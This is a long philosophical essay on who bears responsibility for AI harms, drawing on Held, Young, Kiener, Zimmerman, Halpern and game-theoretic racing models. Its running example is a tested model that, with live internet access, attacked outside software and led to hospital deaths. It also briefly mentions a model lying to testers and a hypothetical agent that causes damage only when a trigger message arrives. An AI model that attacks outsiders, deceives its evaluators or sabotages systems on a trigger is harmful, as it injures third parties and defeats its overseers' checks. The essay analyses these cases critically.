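A government can gather evidence, make decisions and change a policy when somebody shows that it is hurting people. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Virginia Held named states and corporations "among the first candidates for group responsibility", though Radenovic (2024), who quotes the passage, finds it too hasty. A group's decision can differ from the opinions of its members, which is a reason to doubt the view, which a sceptic might hold, that "the government decided" only means that certain ministers and officials did. Suppose a board of three may license an AI model only if it is both safe to use and secure against theft.

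| | Safe to use? | Secure against theft? | Grant the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The members refuse the licence if they vote on it directly, but grant it if they vote on the two questions and then apply the rule. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses dilemmas of this kind, which Philip Pettit made well known, to show that we can't work out what a group will do from its members' attitudes without also knowing its procedure. If the board grants the licence and people get hurt, two of its three members can truthfully say that they were against it. It still makes sense to demand an explanation from the board, because it had a rule, evidence and a way of deciding.

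Governments can therefore meet the conditions of responsibility, though to varying degrees. Britain could have told AISI to disconnect its tests from the internet, but it has much less control over how an American company trains its models. Ministers usually know less about a model than its developer does, but a government that sets up an institute to study dangerous models can hardly claim not to know what the institute has found.

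Some governments have a better excuse than others for weak regulation. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, which discusses clothing factories with abusive conditions, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) blames states that fail to enforce their own labour laws, and sees no excuse for this in the United States. But she accepts that some poor countries are severely constrained, because they desperately need investment and have to compete for it with other poor countries. A poor country that promises light regulation to attract a data centre could make a similar argument more easily than a rich one could.

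### Publics

A democratic public can act through elections and pressure on its representatives. Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, argues that powerful and wealthy states have duties, and that their citizens, as members, have further duties to help put right what the state did wrong and to push it to do more of what it ought to do. These duties seem to apply even to people who voted for the losing side. If AISI owed compensation to the hospital's patients, an opposition voter couldn't fairly refuse to pay her share of the tax.

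*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that Americans, as a political collective, were culpable for voting to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. The example is strong because everyone who voted in 2004 knew there was a war. Hardly any British voter in July 2026 could have known that AISI ran cyber tests with live internet access, let alone voted on it, so the public does not meet the knowledge condition for blame for the hospital deaths. That would change if people read about several such incidents and still kept electing governments that promised to ignore them.

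### Strangers who fail to organise

Users and investors don't make decisions together. Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Gendreau (2020) explains in *Group Duties* that only collectives have both shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. The users of a chatbot are a combination, since they have little in common besides the product.

Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that even a random collection of people can be responsible for doing nothing. In her best-known example, subway passengers who don't know each other watch one person attack another, though together they could easily stop the attack. Held thinks that to be responsible, an agent must be aware of the moral nature of what it is doing, and that a collection of strangers can have this awareness without having a mind of its own. She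 holds the passengers responsible for failing to act as a group when the right action is obvious. When it isn't obvious, they may still be responsible for not forming a group that could decide what to do.

Held also thinks that if the collection is responsible, every member is, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with a different version of the story, in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger. One woman calls the police and begs the others to help her stop him, but they avoid her eyes. The passengers, including her, have failed to act as a group, yet she has done nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that they all failed together, but only those who refused are to blame. That seems right about the woman, and by the same reasoning an investor who tried to organise other shareholders and got no replies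 would not be to blame.

Petersson worries that blame would spread too far. Suppose someone dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Causally, every pair of people who didn't lift it is equally involved in the death, including pairs who never knew about it. Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. He also points out that Held deliberately leaves aside whether a responsible agent deserves blame, so her conclusion is milder than it first sounds.

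The emergency is less obvious to AI users than to Held's passengers. The passengers can all see the attack and could end it in a minute. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters sees a helpful product, and people who do worry about AI disagree about what to do. AI users also have institutions to turn to. Schmid says that people in a well-organised society can often do their part by paying taxes and dialling the right number. A worried user can contact her representative, which is closer to calling for help than to stopping the attacker herself.

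But sometimes no institution can do what is needed. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (Collins 2013) considers who has a duty when only an organised group could act and no such group exists. The unorganised group can't have the duty, because only agents can have duties to act. The individuals can't have it either, because no one can have a duty to do something they can't do. Collins argues that each individual instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. In her later work, these steps include signalling a willingness to cooperate, as a passenger does by asking the others, "Shall we stop him?"

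Elizabeth Cripps reaches a similar conclusion about climate change. She imagines holidaymakers on a beach who see a child drowning and could rescue her only if most of them acted together. She also imagines hundreds of people crowding onto a bridge that holds fifty, with children swimming underneath. Nobody on the bridge means any harm, and none could prevent a collapse by stepping off alone. Her thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, argues that people can be collectively responsible, in a weak sense, for the predictable result of their combined acts, and that this gives them a collective duty to end or remedy the harm. On a University of Edinburgh blog, she describes a "weakly collective duty" to organise at a global level.

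The argument depends on the result being predictable. Everyone who burns petrol adds to warming, and scientists know roughly what warming does. Millions of AI subscriptions predictably pay for more capable models, but people disagree about whether those models will do more harm than good. Users therefore have a weaker duty to organise against AI than drivers have to organise against climate change. Users have a better reason to demand precautions that would be worthwhile whichever side is right, such as keeping dangerous tests away from the public internet.

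### Responsibility without blame

Young thinks looking for somebody to blame is often a mistake. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not hit a worker or locked a fire exit. A retailer, an importer, an exporter, a contractor and several subcontractors may stand between her and the worker. The American retailer J.C. Penney dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Each company in the chain can say that it follows normal business practice and that its competitors would undercut it if it didn't.

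Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. We look for an agent who caused a harm and meets the control and knowledge conditions, and we blame that agent and clear everyone else. She wants to keep this model for factory owners who break the law. But she adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, so shoppers can have it without being guilty of anything. No shopper can change the industry alone, so shoppers have to work with others. The workers share the responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the factories best.

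Under the liability model, a harm is a departure from normal, acceptable conditions, while Young asks whether the normal conditions were acceptable. That question is useful in the hospital case, where the normal conditions included live internet access during cyber tests and a hospital's dependence on software that one tired volunteer could approve. An inquiry that looked only for a culprit might leave both conditions unchanged.

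Still, by structural injustice Young means social processes that put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. Two deaths in one hospital don't fit that description. AI would fit it if, for instance, people with no say in its development regularly bore the risks while investors took the profits, but one accident doesn't establish that this happens.

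Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, think Young gives up on blame too early. She assumes that a person is liable only if the harm would have been avoided or reduced without that person's contribution. But suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, though five could have moved it. No single push was necessary, but all ten people can be liable. Barry and Macdonald would ask whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm and avoided contributing to it without much sacrifice. By that standard, an investor who puts $2 billion into a developer after reading that its models attack strangers, and asks nothing about containment, might well deserve blame, while a customer who pays $20 a month for help with her tax return probably wouldn't.

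### Who should do more

Sharing a responsibility doesn't mean having equal shares of it. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, Young gave four grounds for deciding who should do more:

- **Power:** how much a person or organisation can influence the process.
- **Privilege:** how much they benefit from it, which often also makes it easier for them to act.
- **Interest:** how much they stand to gain from changing it, which is why victims share the responsibility.
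- **Collective ability:** how easily they can act with others through groups that already exist.

For AI, they might apply as follows.

| | Regulator | Large investor | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High where the law lets it demand tests or stop a release | High if its money or votes matter to the company | Very low alone |
| Privilege | Low | High, since it profits from growth | Modest, in the form of a cheap and useful tool |
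| Interest in change | Protecting the public is its job | Mixed, since safety may protect its money but reduce its returns | High, since users bear many of the risks |
| Collective ability | High, through other regulators | High, since a few large investors can meet | Varies, and is higher for members of unions or professional bodies |

The regulator should do the most, and publishing advice isn't enough if it has the power to stop a dangerous release. The investor should use its influence before it invests, when the company most wants to please it. An ordinary user can do little by cancelling her subscription. But if she is a nurse, she knows better than most investors what happens when the hospital's pharmacy software fails, and her union could press the hospital to find out what that software depends on.

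The four grounds aren't weighted. Young offered them as a guide to where people should put their limited energy, so they can't settle a dispute between an investor who says the regulator has more power and a regulator who says the investor makes more money, but they make it hard for either to claim that it should do nothing.

### The judgement of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who should address the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then can revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and participants gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about. For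 each risk, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) also received 4 to 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The experts gave companies that supply computing power and data comparatively low responsibility ratings and considered them among the least vulnerable.

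Because the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, an expert could give both a developer and a government 5 for the same risk, so the study doesn't show which should act first. In their comments, some experts put governments ahead of companies because governments have to protect the public. Others emphasised that developers make the design choices. One preferred to hold users responsible, arguing that if knife makers were held more responsible for stabbings than the attackers, they would make only blunt knives. The study describes users' responsibility as at most moderate in its results but moderate to high in its discussion.

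The experts were judging who should deal with future risks, so a rating of 5 does not mean that a government deserves blame for the July incident. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, without asking about each separately. A government might therefore score highly because it has a duty to act, because it has the power to, or because its failures make things worse. Young thinks power is itself a reason to do more, so she could accept much of the result. She would probably object to the low ratings for the public, because she thinks people at risk have a special reason to help change things. One expert feared that giving the public responsibility would excuse those with more power. That danger is serious if responsibility means blame, but less serious if it means a share in a campaign that others have a duty to support.

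The panel was not representative of the people it judged. Of those who gave their type of employer, only nine worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments. About four in five of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Better sampling wouldn't resolve everything, because Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values.

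### If everyone is guilty

After the Second World War, many Germans who had done nothing criminal declared that they were all guilty. Hannah Arendt thought this mainly helped the people who really were guilty. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she wrote in *Collective Responsibility* (1968). A developer could exploit the same confusion by saying that society wanted AI and must share the blame for what it does. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility spread over many actors ends up with none of them.

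Arendt herself held that guilt is personal, but that people have a political responsibility for what their community does simply because they belong to it. Her objection therefore counts against blaming everyone, but not against giving everyone a duty to help. In the hospital case, taxpayers can owe the patients help without being guilty of their deaths, and their help doesn't clear anyone at AISI or Anthropic who was negligent.

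Young's approach is more exposed to a different criticism, that if nobody is ever to blame for ignoring a forward-looking responsibility, people can ignore it without consequence. Martha Nussbaum made this criticism in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), arguing that someone who has such a responsibility and doesn't take it up becomes guilty of that failure once the time to act has passed. Nussbaum seems right, at least about those who had a clear task and the power to carry it out. If a regulator with authority over cyber tests read AISI's report and did nothing, and a second hospital lost patients in the same way a year later, people could blame the regulator for its own negligence. An ordinary user's task is much vaguer, so we could rarely say when she had failed.

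### The public was never asked

Neither the maintainer nor the hospital's patients agreed to the risk, and it seems unfair to impose a danger on people and then tell them they are responsible for it. This is a strong objection to blaming the public. Matthias's remark that society chooses its risky technologies also looks too simple, because a few companies chose to build powerful models and governments chose to let them.

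Lack of consent is a weaker objection to forward-looking responsibility. Held's passengers didn't ask to be in a subway car with a violent man, but they should still help if they can. A citizen can share responsibility for her government's policies without approving each decision. Few citizens have voted on air traffic rules, and most are content to leave them to officials whom they can question and replace. That arrangement is fair only if people can find out what the officials are allowing. If companies and governments keep the risks secret, the public's main complaint is against them, and its first task is to demand the information.

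### The British proposal

Some of what needs doing requires more than one government. In those cases, countries resemble the strangers in the subway car, except that each is already an organised agent with a budget and officials. Collins's duty to help form a group that can act fits countries better than it fits chatbot users, because countries can meet, negotiate and keep agreements.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. This is close to what Collins asks for, because a government has publicly accepted a forward-looking responsibility, named a task that it can't complete alone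 and signalled that it is willing to cooperate.

Accepting a duty is only a first step, and other countries may refuse to join. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. Waiting for agreement makes sense for rules that would fail if only one country adopted them, but it would be a poor reason to delay precautions Britain can take by itself, such as controlling what its own institute connects to the internet.

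## The view that many parties are each responsible in full

Blaming a developer doesn't clear the deployer, the regulator or the AI system. Harms like the one at the hospital have many contributors, so they raise the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about government decisions, and he thought we should still judge each official's responsibility by what that official caused, knew and could have done.

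Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), where she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while refusing liability for it. In an earlier article, quoted in Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022), Nissenbaum wrote that anyone looking for a person to answer for an injury finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions".

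Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI gives us too many responsible people, and that the real difficulty is what to do with them all. Many people instead conclude that when so many parties are involved, nobody is responsible.

### Answerable without being at fault

Kiener means answerability, not blame. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two conditions are met:

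1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault. Someone can do everything the duty requires and still have to answer because the harm happened anyway. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. He doesn't say these conditions are the only grounds for demanding an answer, so he can agree that AISI owed the real maintainer an explanation in July, when nobody was hurt.

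Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A sober, alert and careful lorry driver runs over and kills a child who has dashed into the road. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, a feeling the driver has about his own part in the death that even a passenger beside him wouldn't share. Kiener asks what the driver owes the child's parents. The driver can't tell them that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. If they ask, he should explain how he was driving and what he saw, and acknowledge his part in the death. His answer can be short, but he owes it even if the parents already know that he did nothing wrong.

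Shoemaker denies that the driver is morally answerable, because he thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and this accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Kiener's argument against him builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we have reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today but rightly worked instead, he should take them tomorrow or make it up to them some other way. The driver had a reason not to hit anyone. He can no longer act on it, but the next best thing he can do includes answering to the parents, because refusing would treat the child's death as none of his business.

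Kiener argues that the driver left a reason unmet because his precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and in this respect he failed. This isn't obvious, since the driver's duty was to drive carefully and he did. Kiener offers his claim as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as something he has proved. The kindness the driver owes the parents doesn't seem to explain this expectation, because a bystander owes them kindness too, and nobody expects her to account for how she was walking.

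In the hospital case, several parties meet both conditions. Anthropic trained the model and had a duty to guard against attacks on strangers. AISI left internet access on and had a duty to contain what it was testing. The maintainer approved the code and had a lighter duty to check it. The hospital relied on the software and had a duty to protect its patients if the software failed. The maintainer might have a good answer just by saying that several contributors seemed to have vouched for the change, but would still be wrong to ignore a letter from one of the families.

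### Full responsibility without sole responsibility

Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that adding another responsible party does not reduce the responsibility of the others. Responsibility, he wrote, "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. The second assassin's presence does not excuse the first, because it changes nothing about what the first did, knew or wanted.

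Danaher worried that blame for an AI disaster, once divided among a large team, might be too weak to match the harm. If Zimmerman is right, the blame isn't divided, and each of twenty engineers who knowingly help to hide a dangerous test result can be as much to blame as one engineer who hid it alone. But a small fault doesn't become more serious because many people commit it. If twenty people each forgot to forward an email, each lapse is still too small to match the harm of two deaths.

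Kiener distinguishes three ways people's acts can be related to a harm. In his examples, an engineer designs the software for a self-driving car and a man owns or operates the car, and neither is careless.

| Causal structure | Example | Who is answerable for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: each act was enough by itself | An anomaly in the engineer's software makes the car accelerate, and so do the operator's settings. Either would have caused the crash. | Both |
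| Joint causation: the acts were enough only together | The software speeds up after mistaking a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet, and the car skids. | Both |
| Pre-empted backup: one act caused the harm, and another would have if the first hadn't | The operator's settings make the car speed up. If they hadn't, a fault in the engineer's backup system would have. | Only the operator |

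The engineer's backup system never caused anything, so she doesn't have to answer for the last crash. If she had been careless, people could still criticise her for building a bad system.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination*, gives the example of two stones that hit a window at the same time. Either stone alone would have broken it, but with slightly less force, so perhaps the two together caused this particular shattering. Kiener thinks joint causation is the most common pattern with AI, and the hospital case fits it because the patients would have been safe if AISI had cut off internet access or if the maintainer had refused the code.

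### Does a larger contribution mean more responsibility?

Even if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people, some people seem to contribute more to an outcome than others. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Bernstein gives the name Proportionality to the natural principle that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much she actually contributed to causing it. She then shows how hard this principle is to apply.

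Either of the two assassins' bullets would have been fatal alone. Suppose another pair shoots an unusually hardy victim, who dies only because both bullets hit him. Theories of causation differ on which pair's members each contribute more to the death. On one family of theories, a cause produces its effect by passing on something physical, such as energy. Each assassin in the first pair then contributes more, because each delivers enough to kill the victim. On another family, a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. Each assassin in the second pair then contributes more, because either could have saved the victim by not shooting.

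Bernstein supports the second ranking with a case in which five soldiers must each press a button to launch a weapon at innocent children. Four press and one refuses, so the weapon doesn't launch, and the one who refused is the hero. But she doesn't think either family of theories gives us the degrees we need. Suppose a scientist lifts a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician sneaks in and presses the launch button. The scientist has supplied far more energy, but the politician is more responsible. The simplest theory in the other family has no degrees, because an outcome either depends on an act or doesn't. In *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, Bernstein argues that if it is indeterminate what caused what, it can also be indeterminate who is morally responsible.

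Kiener thinks she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two people steal twenty paintings, each may be responsible for the ten he carried. A death can't be divided like that, so each of the assassins who shot the hardy man partly caused his whole death. Kiener accepts that people's contributions can differ in size, but thinks this affects only how strong their duty to answer is and whom we should ask first. Someone who made a small contribution still has to answer. That seems right for AI companies, where an engineer may write thousands of lines of code and an executive may only type "approved". Their blame depends much more on what each of them knew than on how much each contributed causally.

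### Three reviewers and a unanimous vote

Suppose an AI company releases a model only if at least two of its three reviewers approve it. They vote at the same time and all approve, and the model later causes serious harm of a kind that a careful reviewer would have foreseen. Each reviewer correctly points out that her vote made no difference, because the company would have released the model on a vote of 2 to 1.

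Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a strict version of the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. None of the three reviewers could have done so, and so by this test, nobody is responsible for the decision they all made. Jiang and Naumov also call this a responsibility gap, but it would arise whether or not the reviewers were approving a machine that learns.

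Lawyers have another test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) explains that an event is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The first and second reviewers' votes were together enough for the release, but the second reviewer's vote alone was not, so the first reviewer's vote was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two votes.

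Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a test that gives degrees. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on that agent alone. After a unanimous vote, we have to change one other reviewer's vote before the release depends on the first reviewer's, so N is 1 and her degree is 1/2. If the vote was 2 to 1, the release already depends on each approval, so N is 0 and both approving reviewers have a degree of 1.

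| Test | Vote of 3 to 0 | Vote of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the release have failed without this reviewer's approval? | No one responsible | Both who approved |
| Could this reviewer have stopped it whatever the others did? | No one responsible | No one responsible |
| Was this vote a necessary element of a sufficient set? | All three | Both who approved |
| Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 for each who approved |

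By Halpern's measure, if a straw poll is 2 to 1 for approval, the two reviewers in favor could halve their responsibility by persuading the third to join them, which can't be right about blame. Halpern measures blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what she believes. If an approving reviewer thinks the other two are equally likely to split or to both approve, her degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 3/4. This measure at least depends on her state of mind, but it falls to 1/2 if she is certain that both colleagues will approve.

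The NESS test gives the most believable answer, that all three reviewers caused the release. Whether they also caused the harm is less clear. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) counts a set of decisions as sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome, and notes that there may be no such set if luck plays a role. The three votes guaranteed the release but probably not the harm. We can still hold the reviewers responsible for exposing people to the risk, as with the man who left his bonfire burning.

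The test also doesn't show how much each reviewer is to blame. Suppose the first had read a report that the model lied to testers, the second relied on a summary that left this out, and the third asked for the report but never received it. All three should answer for their votes, but the first is much more to blame than the others. She can't excuse herself by saying that her vote made no difference, though developers offer a similar excuse when they say that a rival would have released the model anyway.

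A company can also change the rule for approving a release. If every reviewer has a veto, each of them could have stopped the release, so all three are responsible even on the strict test. If one person decides alone, only she is responsible. Voting in turn doesn't help, because after two approvals the last reviewer can't stop the release. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov suggest asking who could have prevented the gap itself. When reviewers vote in turn, the first two could have. If either had refused, the model could still have been released, but only if a later reviewer had passed up a chance to block it, and that reviewer would have been responsible. The last reviewer couldn't have prevented the gap, although she approved the same model on the same evidence. Jiang and Naumov's question may help a company design a committee, but blame shouldn't depend on the order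 in which people vote.

Groups of AI agents can produce the same patterns. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for factories in which AI models command machines. The system records every command with a signature, and after an accident it replays events without particular commands to see what would have changed. It grades causes with a version of Halpern's formula, so if two commands were each enough to cause the accident, each gets 1/2, and a command whose effect never arrived gets 0.

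Du and Chen also show why causing a harm is not enough for guilt. A malicious agent could do damage whenever an innocent agent sends it a message and behave well otherwise. The damage would then depend on the innocent agent's message, and any honest replay would confirm this. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty of its own. Kiener's second condition is weaker because it requires only that the agent had a relevant duty, but it also keeps people from having to answer for everything their acts lead to.

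### The company and its employees

The reviewers' employer may be responsible too. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can be moral agents because they have internal decision structures. These structures settle who decides what and which policies make a decision the company's own. For example, three executives may vote to join a cartel for private reasons, one to please the boss and another to protect a bonus. The company can have a different reason from any of theirs, such as the higher profits that its policies set as a goal.

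In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. An AI company deciding whether to release a model seems to qualify. The release may hurt people, the company employs experts to assess the danger, and it can decide not to release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* notes that philosophers still disagree about whether groups have to meet conditions as strict as those for individuals, especially on intention. If Carlsson is right that being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty, a company is as poor a candidate for blame as Mythos 5. But it can answer for its decision, since it can gather what its staff knew, explain why it chose as it did and change how it makes the next decision.

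In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left a Belgian port in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Pettit worried that if we could blame only individuals, people would have an incentive to organise companies so that nobody in them was ever much to blame. Blaming the company as well gives its members a reason to organise it better.

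Blaming the company doesn't reduce the blame its staff deserve, for the reason Zimmerman gives. Kiener's conditions can help identify which employees are answerable. An engineer who designed the model's rewards and an executive who ignored a warning both contributed and had a duty to prevent attacks on outsiders. A cook in the company canteen also contributed, by feeding the engineers, but had no such duty.

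Employees who objected are harder to judge. A reviewer who loses a vote by 2 to 1 didn't cause the release on any of the tests. If she then spends a week preparing the launch, she contributes to it, and her objection proves that she knew about the risk. Refusing might achieve little, because AI companies are rarely like Bernstein's five soldiers, and a colleague could probably take over her work. She may do more good by staying if she can delay the launch or get another test added. But this justifies staying only if she really tries to do so, and writing one memo before carrying on as usual isn't enough.

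Many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models face this choice, but some would lose more than others by refusing. A junior engineer who would lose her visa if she resigned has a partial excuse that a rich executive lacks.

### Compensation has to add up, but blame doesn't

Suppose the hospital's patients and their families have losses worth £10 million. If the developer pays £6 million and the tester £3 million, £1 million is left for others to pay. The victims shouldn't receive £20 million just because twice as many people were careless, so compensation has to add up to 100 per cent of the loss. This is true even where the law lets victims collect the whole sum from one party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares from them.

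Blame has no fixed total to be divided among the parties. Finding that the tester was reckless wouldn't make the developer any less reckless. Two murderers who each deserve twenty years in prison don't deserve only ten each on the grounds that they worked together. When a company says that it was only 30 per cent responsible, it may be right about how much of the compensation it owes, but it doesn't follow that it is only 30 per cent as much to blame as it would have been without the other parties.

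### Is answerability enough?

Critics can object that Kiener identifies who owes an explanation instead of answering Matthias and Sparrow's question of who deserves blame. Relatives of the dead patients might hear an explanation from every party in the hospital case and still feel that something was missing.

Kiener answers that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. Nobody is responsible for how the planets move, but this isn't a gap, because nobody needs to be. He thinks fair and workable ways of making people answer for AI would build trust and encourage care, and that it is unclear what else we would need blame for. He does allow blame when someone's answers reveal a fault.

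This works well where nobody was at fault, since nobody should satisfy the wish to punish an innocent person. It works less well as a way of making companies careful, because a company that only had to explain itself could prepare the explanation before the launch. Answers are useful only if outsiders can check them and somebody is penalized for giving bad ones. Kiener's own concession supports this, and his proposal is more convincing as an account of what should come before blame than as a substitute for it.

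### When everyone can point to someone else

Naming many responsible parties can also help all of them avoid blame. Jiang and Naumov use the term "diffusion" for cases where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, the opposite of a responsibility gap. They warn that diffusion often leads to a "circle of blame", in which each party accuses the next, and to the bystander effect, in which people who notice a problem leave it to others.

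If Zimmerman is right, the parties can't excuse themselves by blaming one another. If Anthropic said that AISI had switched off the filters, AISI could admit it and still ask what that had to do with the model's training. But companies can use bad arguments to delay an investigation for years. The bystander effect needs a different remedy, which is deciding in advance who must act. A test is safer when one named person must watch the model and stop it if necessary than when any of six people could.

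Kiener himself thinks an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because in practice we can't hold everybody responsible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. His solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. He and David Enoch had each argued earlier that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, and critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable, and that by volunteering she allows others to hold her responsible without treating her unfairly.

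The dilemma seems less severe than he suggests. A public inquiry can question dozens of people. Kiener accepts that some have a stronger duty to answer and that we may approach them first, so the choice needn't be arbitrary. In the hospital case, an inquiry could reasonably start with Anthropic and AISI and turn to the maintainer later. Relying on volunteers is riskier, since those with the most to hide have the least reason to come forward, and a company might press a junior employee to volunteer in their place.

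Goetze also wants people to take responsibility, but starts from the assumption that there may be no human to blame. In one of his examples, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls their position moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins, and it gives the first person reasons to take on some of a wrongdoer's duties.

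Goetze thinks computing professionals are entangled with their systems in this way because they choose the training data and the rewards and decide when training is finished. When a system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened and help to repair the damage. If they built a weapon that killed a child, they should perhaps also give up their military contracts. The entanglement also entitles them to some credit when a system does good. A company that takes credit for its model's medical discoveries therefore can't easily deny any connection to the model's attacks.

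Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. This explains why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country, but it has odd implications for workers. An engineer who thinks of herself mainly as a violinist would owe the families less than a devoted colleague who did exactly the same job. Kiener relies on the duties that come with the job, which are a better measure and also make it harder for managers to leave the apologies to their engineers. Goetze agrees that a senior leader who insists on using an untested system despite warnings from technical staff may be the better person to hold responsible.

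## Whether competition between developers is an excuse

A senior leader who releases an untested model despite warnings from technical staff may reply that there was no choice, because a rival was about to release something similar. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress may accelerate beyond human control and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. If the pressure is as strong as they say, perhaps nobody deserves blame for giving in to it.

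### The racing game

Game theorists usually model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by making the selfish choice, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither made it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a version of it to set out the view they oppose. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The numbers in their version of the dilemma show only which outcomes each developer prefers.

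| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. A developer in this position can race even if it sincerely wants everyone to hold back.

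### Why a bigger disaster might not help

It seems natural to expect that developers would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't, using a model first published in December 2025. Two players compete to deploy AGI. V is the value of an AGI that works as intended, π is the probability that it does, D is what a catastrophe would cost each player, I is the cost of building the system, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The player who deploys first can expect

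L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player who follows can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

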